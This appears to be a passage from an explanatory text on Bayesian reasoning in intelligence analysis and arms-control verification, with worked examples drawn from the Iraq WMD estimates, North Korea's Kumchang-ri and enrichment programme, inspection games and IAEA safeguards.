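Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report one trial. In the ACH group, 36% picked the right tribe as their first choice, compared with 33% of the others. Only 12% of the ACH users took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the others. Ignoring these base rates made the man seem about as likely to be an Acanda as a Conda, although the Conda were six times as numerous. ACH has no step for base rates, which are easy to overlook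 because they don't look like evidence about the particular case.

Of the 25 people who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), only five followed its rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The 19 had good reason, because the rule can favor a hypothesis that explains almost nothing. Suppose one hypothesis strongly fits four items of evidence and strongly conflicts with a fifth, while another weakly fits one item, weakly conflicts with one and is unrelated to the other three. Under the usual scoring, the second hypothesis wins because it gets one penalty point and the first gets two.

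Other experiments are not much more encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only in people with no professional experience of analysis. The study had only 24 participants, and the professionals had shown less bias to begin with. A later experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence about Iraq. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people, though the groups were small.

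Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university staff and students. Heuer's layout did not reduce bias, but the reverse layout, with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in a second study showed no confirmation bias, so the problem ACH is meant to fix may be less common than Heuer thought. The paper also describes a trial by Maegherman and colleagues in which ACH did not change how guilty 191 law students thought a suspect was. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they had used the matrix. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of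 it might be useful.

ACH has defenders too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 study in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found significant advantages for ACH. In a 2017 review, Stephen Coulthart rated the evidence for the method as highly credible. Mandel and colleagues call that rating unwarranted because the samples were small and the control groups poor. Another defence is that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses correctly and need not produce exact probabilities. Mandel and colleagues tested this and found that the two groups ranked the tribes about equally badly.

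A better reply is that intelligence problems are unlike the tribe puzzle. Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, with unreliable and sometimes deceptive information, and that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. Their answer is reasonable for weighing evidence, but the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses and a truth serum, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of a missing explanation or suspect a source, which is what mattered in the yellow rain case.

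Heuer also thought a matrix would help colleagues see where they disagreed and leave a record for others to check. There is little evidence yet on whether it helps colleagues see their disagreements. It plausibly does leave a record others can check, but in the British trial the final conclusion matched the person's own matrix in only 64% of cases.

Simple statistics improved the answers more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 people brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from errors cancelling out, and averaging random numbers also reduced error. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not. Averaging the answers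 of only two or three people achieved most of the reduction in error.

### Reports that share a source

Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent given the hypothesis. Suppose the prior probability that a factory makes weapons is 10%, and three people report that it does, with each report having a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds are 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 7.1, and the probability is 88%. If the second and third people are copying the first, only one report counts, so the odds are 1/9 × 4 = 0.44, and the probability is 31%.

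When reports are partly dependent, the analyst has to ask how much each one adds to those before it. In one example, a witness reports weapons 80% of the time if the factory makes them and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the first report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Each later witness has a 50% chance of repeating the first and otherwise reports independently. After a first report of weapons, the chance that the second witness also reports them is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the factory makes weapons and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it doesn't. The second report therefore has a ratio of only 1.5, and so does the third. Together the three reports have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 50%.

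The US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in 2005 that the case for Iraq having mobile germ factories had depended almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. His claims, which he had made up, reached American analysts in nearly 100 separate reports.

Even a single report is distinct from the event it describes. *Intelligence Analysis*, a textbook on reasoning from evidence, separates a human source's credibility (whether he is honest, objective and observant) from his competence (whether he had access to what he describes and understood it). For example, an honest guard may not know what a fermenter is for. A feature found at 80% of guilty plants and 4% of innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 20 if the analyst sees it herself. If she relies on a source who reports the feature 90% of the time when it is there and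 10% of the time when it isn't, the ratio falls to 0.74/0.132, or about 5.6. Most of the loss comes from false reports about innocent plants.

Signals can also be more informative together than separately. The textbook's example comes from before September 2001. There was a warning that terrorists might use airliners against the World Trade Center, and separate news that men at American flying schools wanted to learn to steer large aircraft but not to take off or land. Each was easy to dismiss, and the agencies that held them did not combine them. Checking every combination is impractical, because 25 items have more than 33 million combinations of two or more. Analysts need some idea of what they are looking for, but that brings back the risk of seeing it everywhere.

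### Tanker trucks and satellite passes

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. According to the 2005 commission, they relied too heavily on satellite images of "Samarra-type" tanker trucks at suspected sites. Analysts associated these trucks with Iraq's handling of chemical munitions around the time of the 1991 war, and treated them as a sign that chemical weapons were present or being moved. But Iraq could also use such trucks for ordinary purposes, including carrying water.

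The satellite sightings all depended on the belief that innocent depots would rarely have the trucks, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggested. A shared assumption causes the same problem as a shared source. If there is a 30% chance that the belief is wrong and that innocent depots have the trucks just as often as guilty ones, the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many trucks the satellites find. A 10% prior could then rise to at most 27%. To raise it further, the analyst has to check how often the trucks appear at depots known to be innocent.

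The commission also found that analysts did not understand how the pictures were collected. They thought activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing in 2002, but the United States had begun to photograph those sites more often, which may have explained the apparent increase.

Suppose trucks visit an innocent depot on 10% of days and a guilty one on 20%. Two sightings in five pictures, taken on different days, favour guilt by a ratio of about 2.8. Two sightings in 20 pictures favour innocence by about 2 to 1, because a guilty depot would produce about four on average. An analyst who hears only "two sightings" cannot tell which hypothesis they favour, so whoever collects the pictures also has to report how many showed no trucks.

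Analysts can also search many sites. If 2% of innocent sites have some odd feature on a given day and analysts examine 100 of them, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look odd. A report on only that site would make it seem much more suspicious than it is.

### When a search finds nothing

How much a search that finds nothing should lower suspicion depends on how likely it was to find a weapon if one was there. If the probability that a site is hiding a weapon is 20% before the search, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A search that would find a hidden weapon 70% of the time has a 30% probability of finding nothing at a site with a weapon and a 100% probability at a site without one. Finding nothing therefore lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the probability to 7%. If the search would find a hidden weapon only 20% of the time, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the probability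 to 17%. An inspector who reports finding no evidence should therefore also estimate how likely she was to find it if there was a weapon.

It would take five or six of the weaker searches to do as much as the stronger one, and they would have to be independent. But searches often fail for the same reason. For example, if the weapon is in a tunnel hidden from satellites, ten satellite pictures are no more informative than one.

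If finding something would raise the probability of guilt, finding nothing cannot also raise it. In the example with the 70% search, there is a 14% chance of finding the weapon, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 86% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 7%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 20%. An analyst who would become more suspicious either way should have been more suspicious before the search, or has misjudged one of the results.

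*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against ruling out deception because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. Finding no signs should lower the probability of deception a little after a weak search, and by more after a systematic one.

### Models of North Korea's enrichment programme

In 2010, North Korea showed American visitors a centrifuge hall. One of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker of Stanford University, estimated that it held about 2,000 machines, but the visit did not reveal how many more the country had elsewhere. In *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment*, Bistline, Blum and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate that number from the parts that centrifuges need.

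The study started with 30 components, materials and machines. Two experts narrowed these to seven that might be scarce: a strong aluminium alloy, two grades of maraging steel (a very strong steel), pivot bearings, ring magnets, special oils and electronic controllers. For each one, the experts judged whether North Korea could make it and whether the country had obtained it from Europe, Russia, China, Iran or Pakistan. They also gave low and high estimates of the amounts.

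The model combined these judgements in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. It then drew 10,000 possible sets of stocks from the resulting probabilities. For each set, it calculated the mix of centrifuges that would enrich the most uranium.

The standard measure of enrichment capacity is the separative work unit (SWU), and North Korea claimed 8,000 kg SWU a year for the hall that Hecker saw. The model gives an 81% chance that the country's total capacity was larger than this, with a median of 35,400. The most likely value, about 35,000, would be enough for four to six bombs a year. The model also gives a 14% chance that the capacity was close to zero, because North Korea might have lacked the ring magnets or oils that centrifuges need. Hecker put the chance that he had been shown a fake plant at under 5%, but he based this on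 seeing the hall himself, whereas the model's estimate was based on supplies.

Bistline and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and their own tests show how much the results depend on the assumptions. The first version assumed that each country decided whether to export independently of the others. When the experts allowed for one supplier's cheating encouraging others, the median rose by nearly half, to 52,200, and the chance of exceeding 8,000 rose to 86%. This change had a larger effect than removing the most likely bottleneck, since unlimited pivot bearings would have raised the original median to only 43,300. Unlimited supplies of all the materials would have raised it to over 170,000.

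The model also assumes that North Korea makes the best possible use of its stocks. In a real programme, some parts break and some machines are badly built, so for any given stock the result is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. All the judgements came from three experts at one university, who probably relied on much of the same information. Drawing 10,000 samples makes the arithmetic precise but doesn't correct errors that the experts share.

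In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among long rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. The photographs make a near-zero capacity very hard to believe, at least for recent years, but they do not show whether 35,400 was a good estimate for 2014.

Such a model lets a critic change one input and see the effect on the estimates. If an analyst learned of four shipments of aluminium by sea from China, for instance, the network's estimate of the aluminium received from there would rise by 400 tons on average, and the capacity estimate would rise with it. An analyst with only a general impression of the programme would find it hard to say how much the shipments should change that impression.

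### Expert-built networks for judging a site

Bayesian networks can also help judge what a single site is for. *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models Supporting Nuclear Nonproliferation* (White, Gastelum and Whitney, 2014) describes a network from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for assessing whether public information about a nuclear facility, such as its location, security and safety features, is consistent with the facility's declared use. Specialists built their knowledge into the network so that analysts without their training could use it.

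A network is useful here because many suspicious features share an innocent cause. Suppose that 90% of weapons plants have armed guards and 90% have special air filters, independently of each other. Among innocent plants, 20% handle dangerous materials, and these have guards and filters just as often as weapons plants do. Of the other innocent plants, only 10% have guards and 10% have filters, again independently. Overall, 26% of innocent plants have guards and 26% have filters.

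An analyst who treats the guards and filters as independent gets a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.26)², or about 12. But innocent plants tend to have both or neither, and 17% of them have both, so the correct ratio is 0.81/0.17, or about 4.8. Starting from a 10% prior, the incorrect ratio gives a probability of 57%, and the correct one gives 35%. If the analyst already knows that the plant handles dangerous materials, the guards and filters provide no further evidence.

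These links in the network need to be correct, and specialists may overlook one just as analysts overlooked the bees. White and colleagues recognised that such models need validation. This is difficult because the purpose of a suspected site is rarely established for certain, and the specialists who build a model usually know the few cases where it was. A fair test would use sites that the specialists had not seen and whose purpose is now known, with only the evidence available before that purpose was discovered.

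## When the observed party shapes what is seen

A network built from known cases is reliable only if the next suspect behaves like the earlier ones, and a government that knows what analysts look for has good reason to behave differently. In 1995 American satellites spotted India preparing a nuclear test, and the US ambassador showed Indian officials some of the evidence to persuade them to stop. India called off the test but had learned something about what the satellites could detect. When India tested in May 1998, American officials first heard about it from CNN, according to *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a dissertation from the RAND Corporation's graduate school.

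Hiding a feature lowers its likelihood ratio. Suppose 80% of guilty plants and 4% of innocent ones have a feature, which gives a ratio of 20. If half the guilty owners with the feature learn to hide it, analysts will see it at only 40% of guilty plants, and the ratio falls to 10. Not seeing the feature also becomes weaker evidence of innocence. Before anyone hid it, not seeing it cut the odds of guilt to about a fifth of their previous value (20/96), but now it cuts them only to five-eighths (60/96).

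Innocent parties react too. Honest owners who know the feature alarms inspectors may avoid it. If only 1% of them still have it, the ratio rises to 40, even though half the guilty are hiding it. But an unarmed state may want to look armed, and if 20% of innocent parties display the feature for that reason, the ratio drops to 2. An analyst therefore needs to know how common the feature is among parties who know they are being watched, and can't get that figure from most past cases.

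### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis used "signal" more narrowly than analysts usually do, to mean a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a promise or a diplomatic warning. Dishonest governments can send signals as easily as honest ones can. He used "index" for a statement or action that observers believe is tied to what a government can do or wants to do, and is therefore hard to fake.

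Battleship construction was a good index between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote British, American and French officials who all thought it very hard to build a battleship in secret. An empty shipyard was therefore better evidence of restraint than a declaration. But an index is reliable only if the observer is right about what is hard to fake, and Jervis warned that governments will try to manipulate the indices others trust. The chicken feed Iraq made at Al Hakam looked like an index of a civilian plant, but a plant designed for anthrax could also make it.

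An innocent party can prove its innocence by an act that a guilty one would find too costly. If both put the same value on being believed, the condition is:

cost to an innocent party < value of being believed < cost to a guilty party

Suppose a state under suspicion gains 5 points from being believed. An innocent state that opens a site to inspectors loses 1 point from the disruption, while a guilty state loses 10 because it would lose its weapons programme. Only the innocent state would open the site, so opening it proves its innocence. If the guilty state could reduce its loss to 3 by clearing the site beforehand, both would open it and the visit would prove little. If even an innocent state would lose 6 because visitors would learn its other secrets, both would refuse.

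### Refusing access

A refusal to admit inspectors is strong evidence of guilt only if innocent states rarely refuse, though governments often treat it almost as a confession. If 90% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a 20% probability of guilt to 69%. If 60% of innocent states would refuse, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 27%.

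Coe and Vaynman give a reason to expect many innocent refusals. In their model, one state might arm and a rival might monitor it. The rival needs enough access to make cheating unattractive, but its inspectors will also see things that would help it in a war. Because the rival cannot credibly promise to ignore them, the first state can tolerate only so much access. If that is less than the rival needs, the two cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

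Britain resisted inspections of its forces in the early 1930s to hide how weak they were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France relied on a British promise of help against Germany. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same argument to AI, where records that prove compliance might also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips.

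Fear of spying can also be a pretext. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Soviet military opposed inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership eventually decided that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. This reason for refusing inspections is still innocent, in that it has nothing to do with hidden missiles, but a government can overrule it.

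The missile talks also suggest that a refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when the proposed inspections are less intrusive. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept them at its own factories, so a Soviet refusal was weak evidence of cheating. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A state that was not cheating would find this much easier to accept, so a refusal would have been more suspicious.

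North Korea's behaviour in 1992 and 1993 is a clear case of a diagnostic refusal. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a retired CIA analyst's account, describes how the country told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium and offered to let inspectors visit any site, declared or not. The agency then found inconsistencies in the declaration, and American satellite images showed what looked like camouflaged nuclear waste sites near the reprocessing plant. Waste samples could have helped show how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea refused access to the sites, and when the agency formally demanded special inspections, the country announced that it would leave the NPT.

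North Korea said that the sites were military, a reason an innocent state might also have for refusing inspection. But it had just offered to open any site, sampling waste would have exposed few other secrets, and leaving the treaty was a drastic step to take to keep visitors out. The refusal was good evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It was much weaker evidence of how much more, or of whether North Korea had a bomb. In November 1993 an American intelligence estimate reportedly gave a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already made one or two weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and three officials who worked on the policy later called the estimate "precision without accuracy".

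### The empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for economic and diplomatic concessions. American analysts soon began arguing over whether it was cheating at Kumchang-ri, an underground site to the northwest. Satellites had recorded tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The military construction unit that had built Yongbyon was working on the site, the excavated soil suggested that it had room for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

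The Defense Intelligence Agency was certain that the site was nuclear. In an interview quoted by CNN (2013), the national security adviser recalled that the agency's analysts had told the White House the hole was perfectly suited for a reactor. The CIA was more sceptical, and a senior official looking at the same evidence saw possible innocent explanations for almost all of it. North Korea puts much of its military and industry underground, and army engineers dig for many purposes. The evidence fitted a reactor well, but nobody seems to have established how often similar evidence would appear at other North Korean tunnels.

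*The New York Times* reported the suspicion on 17 August 1998. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that intelligence officials had leaked it to influence policy. In October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*, a South Korean opposition lawmaker went further. He said that the wiring, the dam and the elite engineers proved that the facilities at Kumchangni and a nearby site were nuclear, and that North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

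North Korea demanded $300 million to let inspectors visit. In March 1999 it settled for help with growing potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association, while the United States continued to send food aid that it described as purely humanitarian. CNN says North Korea agreed to the visit in exchange for 100,000 tons of potatoes. NTI reports that 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, arrived after the visit. The demand for money was poor evidence of either guilt or innocence. A guilty state might have demanded an impossible sum to keep inspectors out, but an innocent one might have demanded the same sum because it saw that Washington would pay a lot to look.

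Fourteen Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May. They measured and filmed all the underground areas at their own pace. Their official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes a large tunnel complex, almost all of it still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to conceal part of the site.

The empty tunnel was weaker evidence than it seemed. State Department spokesman James Rubin explained that construction had not reached the stage at which any relevant equipment would be expected, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). A tunnel meant for a reactor would also have been empty at that stage, so finding no equipment had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

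The tunnels' size and layout were much better evidence. FAS reports that American experts judged them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor of the Yongbyon type and not well designed for reprocessing. If 10% of tunnels dug for either purpose and 80% of other tunnels would look unsuitable (invented figures), this finding would lower the probability that these tunnels were dug for either purpose from 50% to about 11%.

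North Korea may have planned something nuclear at the site, then given up or changed the design once the site was public. The visit could not exclude this. It is more plausible than the sceptics' suspicion that North Korea had removed equipment during the nine months between the newspaper story and the visit, because a finished hall would have been hard to turn back into bare rock. The official report claimed only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present", and added that substantial modifications could make it usable. Washington File's *Text* (2000) reports that a second American team found the site unchanged, unfinished and empty in May 2000, but North Korea was unlikely to resume secret work at a site that foreigners had arranged to revisit.

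NTI goes further than the official report, saying inspectors found the site was not nuclear-related. It also relays a defector's claim that the tunnels ventilated an underground uranium mill about 30 km away. That claim passed through a Chinese debriefing and a Korean translation, and it is hard to see why anyone would send a mill's fumes so far.

The Defense Intelligence Agency was probably wrong about Kumchang-ri. Gary Samore, a White House official, had urged the administration to take the agency's analysis seriously, and he told CNN that this was the biggest mistake of his career as a civil servant. But the visit could clear only that site, and North Korea went on to build centrifuges elsewhere. Paying for access also gave North Korea a reason to keep other harmless sites looking suspicious.

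### Iraq's deliberate ambiguity

Iraq had essentially given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s, but for years it behaved as if it still had something to hide. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted the Security Council to believe he had disarmed, so that it would lift sanctions, but wanted Iran to suspect he had not. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. When someone suggested removing all doubt, he refused because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack.

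Coe and Vaynman think that investigators overrated the importance of Iran and that Saddam mainly feared the inspections themselves. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. A thorough search would have covered Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places.

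That pattern cannot settle the question, because the Special Security Office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, and Iraq would have kept inspectors out of the same buildings if it had still been hiding them. Captured recordings are better evidence, because Saddam and his officials did not expect foreigners to be listening when they discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. His statement fits both accounts, since a leader can bluff about his weapons and also fear what inspectors might reveal about his defences.

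Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had also made its innocence harder to prove by secretly destroying much of its stock in 1991 without keeping proper records.

Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how doubt can protect a weak state. The state decides whether to try to build an advanced weapon, then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A stronger power then decides whether to attack. A hawkish power attacks regardless, a dovish one never does, and an opportunist would attack an unarmed state but not one it thinks is armed. There is also a small chance that the weak state's leader is a dangerous type who might share the weapon with terrorists.

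Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 6 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it thinks the state is less than 25% likely to be armed. A state that seems 30% likely to be armed is then as safe from the opportunist as one known to be armed.

The model has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one equilibrium, the weak state always tries to arm, because an opportunist will attack if the state turns out to be unarmed, and it admits inspectors only if it has succeeded. Refusal then shows that the state is *unarmed*, the reverse of the usual inference. In another, the state always refuses, so refusal doesn't show whether it is armed. An armed state refuses because revealing the weapon would make its leader look like the dangerous type.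 A normal leader may not arm, since uncertainty about his weapons already protects him.

Ambiguity can therefore reduce the spread of weapons, and in some cases even the stronger power is better off without inspections. This holds only if weapons are expensive enough for doubt to be an attractive substitute for them, but not so expensive that the state would stay unarmed anyway. The stronger power also makes mistakes. It may attack a state that turns out to be armed, or leave alone an unarmed one that it would have attacked had it known.

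In Iraq's case, doubt about its weapons helped bring on the attack. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a "tough dove", a power that would leave an unarmed state alone but would attack an armed one in case its leader is dangerous. The United States of 2003 arguably looked more like a tough dove than an opportunist. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* fits Iraq better, because it models a state with one enemy that would be tempted by its weakness and another that would be alarmed by its growing strength.

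Suppose Iran would attack Iraq if it thought the chance that Iraq had weapons was below 25%, and the United States would attack if it thought the chance was above 40%. If both saw the same evidence, Iraq would be safe as long as they put the chance between 25% and 40%. If the American threshold fell to 20%, at least one of them would attack whatever the estimate. Something like this may have happened after the attacks of September 2001, when Washington became much less willing to tolerate such risks.

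### How much detection is enough to deter

Inspectors don't have to catch every violator to discourage cheating. In the simplest inspection game, a state gains b if it cheats successfully, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing extra if it complies. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − p) × b − p × c

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which gives:

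p ≥ b / (b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 4, a 20% chance of detection is enough. Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the requirement to about 11%, while raising the gain to 4 instead increases it to 50%. An inspector who always finds cheating when inspecting can visit at random on a fifth of occasions, but one who finds it only half the time has to visit on two-fifths.

If states never cheated, an inspector who wanted to save money would stop looking, and states would again gain by cheating. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1, always catches a violation in time, and prevents a loss of 50. If neither side can commit in advance, the only equilibrium has the inspector visiting 20% of the time and the state cheating 2% of the time, because at that rate the expected loss a visit prevents equals its cost. Harsher penalties would reduce the number of visits but leave the 2% unchanged. To eliminate cheating,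 the inspector has to commit to visiting slightly more than 20% of the time, even when it expects to find nothing.

The 20% depends on several assumptions that often fail:

- **Detection leads to punishment.** If other governments punish only half the violators that inspectors catch, and the rest keep their gains, the required chance of detection doubles to 40%.
- **Innocent states are safe.** If a complying state has a 10% chance of suffering the penalty anyway, compliance is worth less, and the requirement rises to 28%.
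- **The violator knows the odds.** Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the violator believes in. Secret methods may catch more cheats but deter fewer, while revealing them can teach a state what to hide, as happened with India.
- **The penalty matters to the violator.** A government that expects its enemies to try to overthrow it whatever it does has little more to lose by cheating. As c approaches zero, the required chance of detection approaches 100%. Saddam had some reason to see his position this way, since the United States was supporting his domestic opponents.

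Timing also matters, because it may be impossible to punish a state once it has the weapon. Coe and Vaynman's model includes this risk and implies closer monitoring when a state can arm quickly or when a successful violation would greatly change the balance of power. They note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, since one extra bomb matters far less to a state that already has 100.

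The simple game also treats the chance of detection as a single number, although a violator can often choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 60% of violations at declared plants but only 5% at undeclared ones, a state that can build an undeclared plant faces a 5% chance of detection, well below the 20% needed to deter it. Better inspections at declared plants would not change this.

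## How arms control regimes turn suspicion into a finding

Even good detection deters nobody if governments never act on it, and they usually have to decide before they are certain. How sure they should be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a state is violating an agreement, F the cost of accusing it falsely, and M the cost of missing a real violation. An accusation then costs (1 − p) × F on average and silence costs p × M, so accusing is the better choice when:

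p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold for making an accusation is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. A government can therefore be right to accuse a state that is probably innocent if a miss would be much worse than a false accusation.

### Asking, inspecting, accusing and striking

Governments have responses milder than an accusation and at least one that is much harsher. The table keeps the harm from a miss at 100 and varies only the harm from responding to an innocent state. All the numbers are invented.

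| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | 1 | 1% |
| Inspect | 5 | 5% |
| Accuse formally | 50 | 33% |
| Strike | 400 | 80% |

Asking a question takes little more than a letter. An inspection takes money and staff, disrupts the site and may expose unrelated secrets. A false accusation makes the accuser's next accusation less believable and may drive an innocent state out of the treaty. A military strike kills people and may convince a government without a weapons programme that it needs one.

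Using 100 as the loss from a miss for every response assumes that each one would prevent the whole loss. If a strike would only delay a weapons programme and so prevent half the loss, the threshold for striking would rise to 400/450, or 89%.

The rule also compares each response only with doing nothing, although officials can try several in turn. With these numbers, officials would not accuse the state at a probability of 20%, but they would inspect, and the result might justify an accusation or end the matter. A strike has to be better than both inaction and further inspection, so it is harder to justify while inspectors still have access.

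Two governments that agree on the probability of a violation can still disagree about what to do, because missing a real one would harm one of them more. A country within range of the suspected weapon will usually accept more false alarms than a country on another continent.

Evidence rarely settles directly whether a state is hiding a weapon. Treaties deal with this partly by imposing duties that are easier to check, such as declaring material, answering questions and admitting inspectors. A state that neglects these duties breaks the agreement even if nobody can tell whether it has a weapon.

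### How nuclear inspectors build a case

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. IAEA inspectors count and measure the material, then use seals and cameras to keep track of it between visits. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

These checks missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 because they covered only declared material. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state reports more of its activities and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. The agency also began to assess each state as a whole, comparing its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

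Analysts need to know what a secret programme would look like. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Physical Model catalogues the signs that each step towards bomb material should produce and grades them as strong, medium or weak. A part made specially for centrifuges is a strong indicator of enrichment, while an aluminium alloy that aircraft makers also buy is a weak one. These grades are rough likelihood ratios expressed in words. Several weak indicators together are substantial evidence only if they don't share an innocent explanation.

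A weak indicator can still show inspectors where to look. Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018), in *Open Source Analysis*, started from a single Iranian news report and used commercial satellite images, some of them free, to locate a nuclear waste site at Anarak. Nearby they found a small new ore-processing plant beside a reopened mine. The mine contains copper, nickel, cobalt and arsenic as well as uranium, so the plant might have nothing to do with nuclear work.

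Acquisition path analysis helps the agency decide which indicators to look for first. Analysts map the routes a state could take to get weapons-usable material, such as diverting it from a declared plant or enriching uranium at a secret one, and estimate how long each route would take. The agency then plans its inspections around those routes.

*A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options* (Edmunds and Strait, 1989) describes a similar method for missile treaties, based on the chance of escaping detection at each step. In its simplest example, the Soviet Union can secretly make missile components in two ways, with an 80% or a 90% chance of escaping detection. It can assemble them in two ways (70% or 60%) and deploy them in one (90%). The safest route has a 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 57% chance of escaping detection, so the verifiers have a 43% chance of catching it.

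Suppose the verifiers concentrate on the method of making components that is harder to detect, and cut its chance of escaping detection from 90% to 50%. The Soviet Union would switch to the other method, and the overall chance of detection would rise only to about 50%. The verifiers could achieve the same result by cutting the chance of escaping detection at deployment from 90% to 80%, because every route includes deployment. Edmunds and Strait accept that such probabilities are subjective and recommend separate calculations where experts disagree.

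Inspectors collect environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories then search for particles of processed uranium. A particle in a building where the state declared no uranium is strong evidence that nuclear material, or something that had touched it, was once there, but weaker evidence of who brought it or why. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand foreign parts. Two years later, after testing parts from Pakistan, the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this explanation for most of the particles.

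In a later investigation, the agency asked Iran in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear material. According to IAEA (2025), inspectors visited three undeclared places in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium particles at each. Iran had already extensively cleared a fourth. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its board in June 2025 that Iran had either not answered questions about the particles or given answers that were not technically credible. He concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the agency found no evidence of a current secret programme.

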